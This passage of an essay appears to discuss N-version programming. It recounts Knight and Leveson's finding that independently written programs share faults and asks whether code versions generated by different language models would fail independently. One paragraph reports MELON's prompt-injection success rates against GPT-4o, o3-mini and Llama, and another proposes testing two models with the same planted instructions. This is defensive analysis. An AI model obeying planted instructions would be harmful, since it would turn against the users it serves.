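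Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, and limited precision made the two comparisons disagree in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one way. The specification didn't cause these mistakes, and programs from the two universities shared them. The program by the student with the most experience with such systems shared several faults with others.

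By the published counts, when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% overall. The second program was therefore about 26 times as likely to fail as independence predicts, but it would still have caught 98% of the first one's failures. That is less dependence than the nuclear handbook's "low" level, which implies that the second fails at least 5% of the time when the first does. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still work, only not as well as the theory predicted.

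Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem, and supporters of N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a later paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, also challenges the assumption that versions fail independently, arguing that experiments can't justify it for software that must almost never fail.

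The question has returned because generating programs with language models takes little work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes all of them, the versions may be less alike than copies but more alike than programs written by 27 students. A second model from another company should be more independent, though companies train their models on much of the same public text.

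MELON's tests give limited evidence on whether different models make the same errors, but the published results conflict. One of the four kinds of attack succeeded far more often than the others against OpenAI's GPT-4o (51%) and o3-mini (30%). In the results table, the kind that worked least well on those two models succeeded most often against Meta's Llama (63%). But Zhu and colleagues write that this kind was the least successful, and Llama's four figures are in the order one would expect if they had been entered in reverse. If they were, all three models shared the same main weakness, and adding a second model from a different company would protect less than one might expect. If the table is right, Llama would have resisted many of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o.

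Developers could measure this by repeating Knight and Leveson's count with two models in place of the students' programs, giving both models the same planted instructions. Even a low count would be less reassuring than for the anti-missile programs, which were tested on random inputs. An attacker who found one of the 1,255 inputs that made two programs fail could use it every time.
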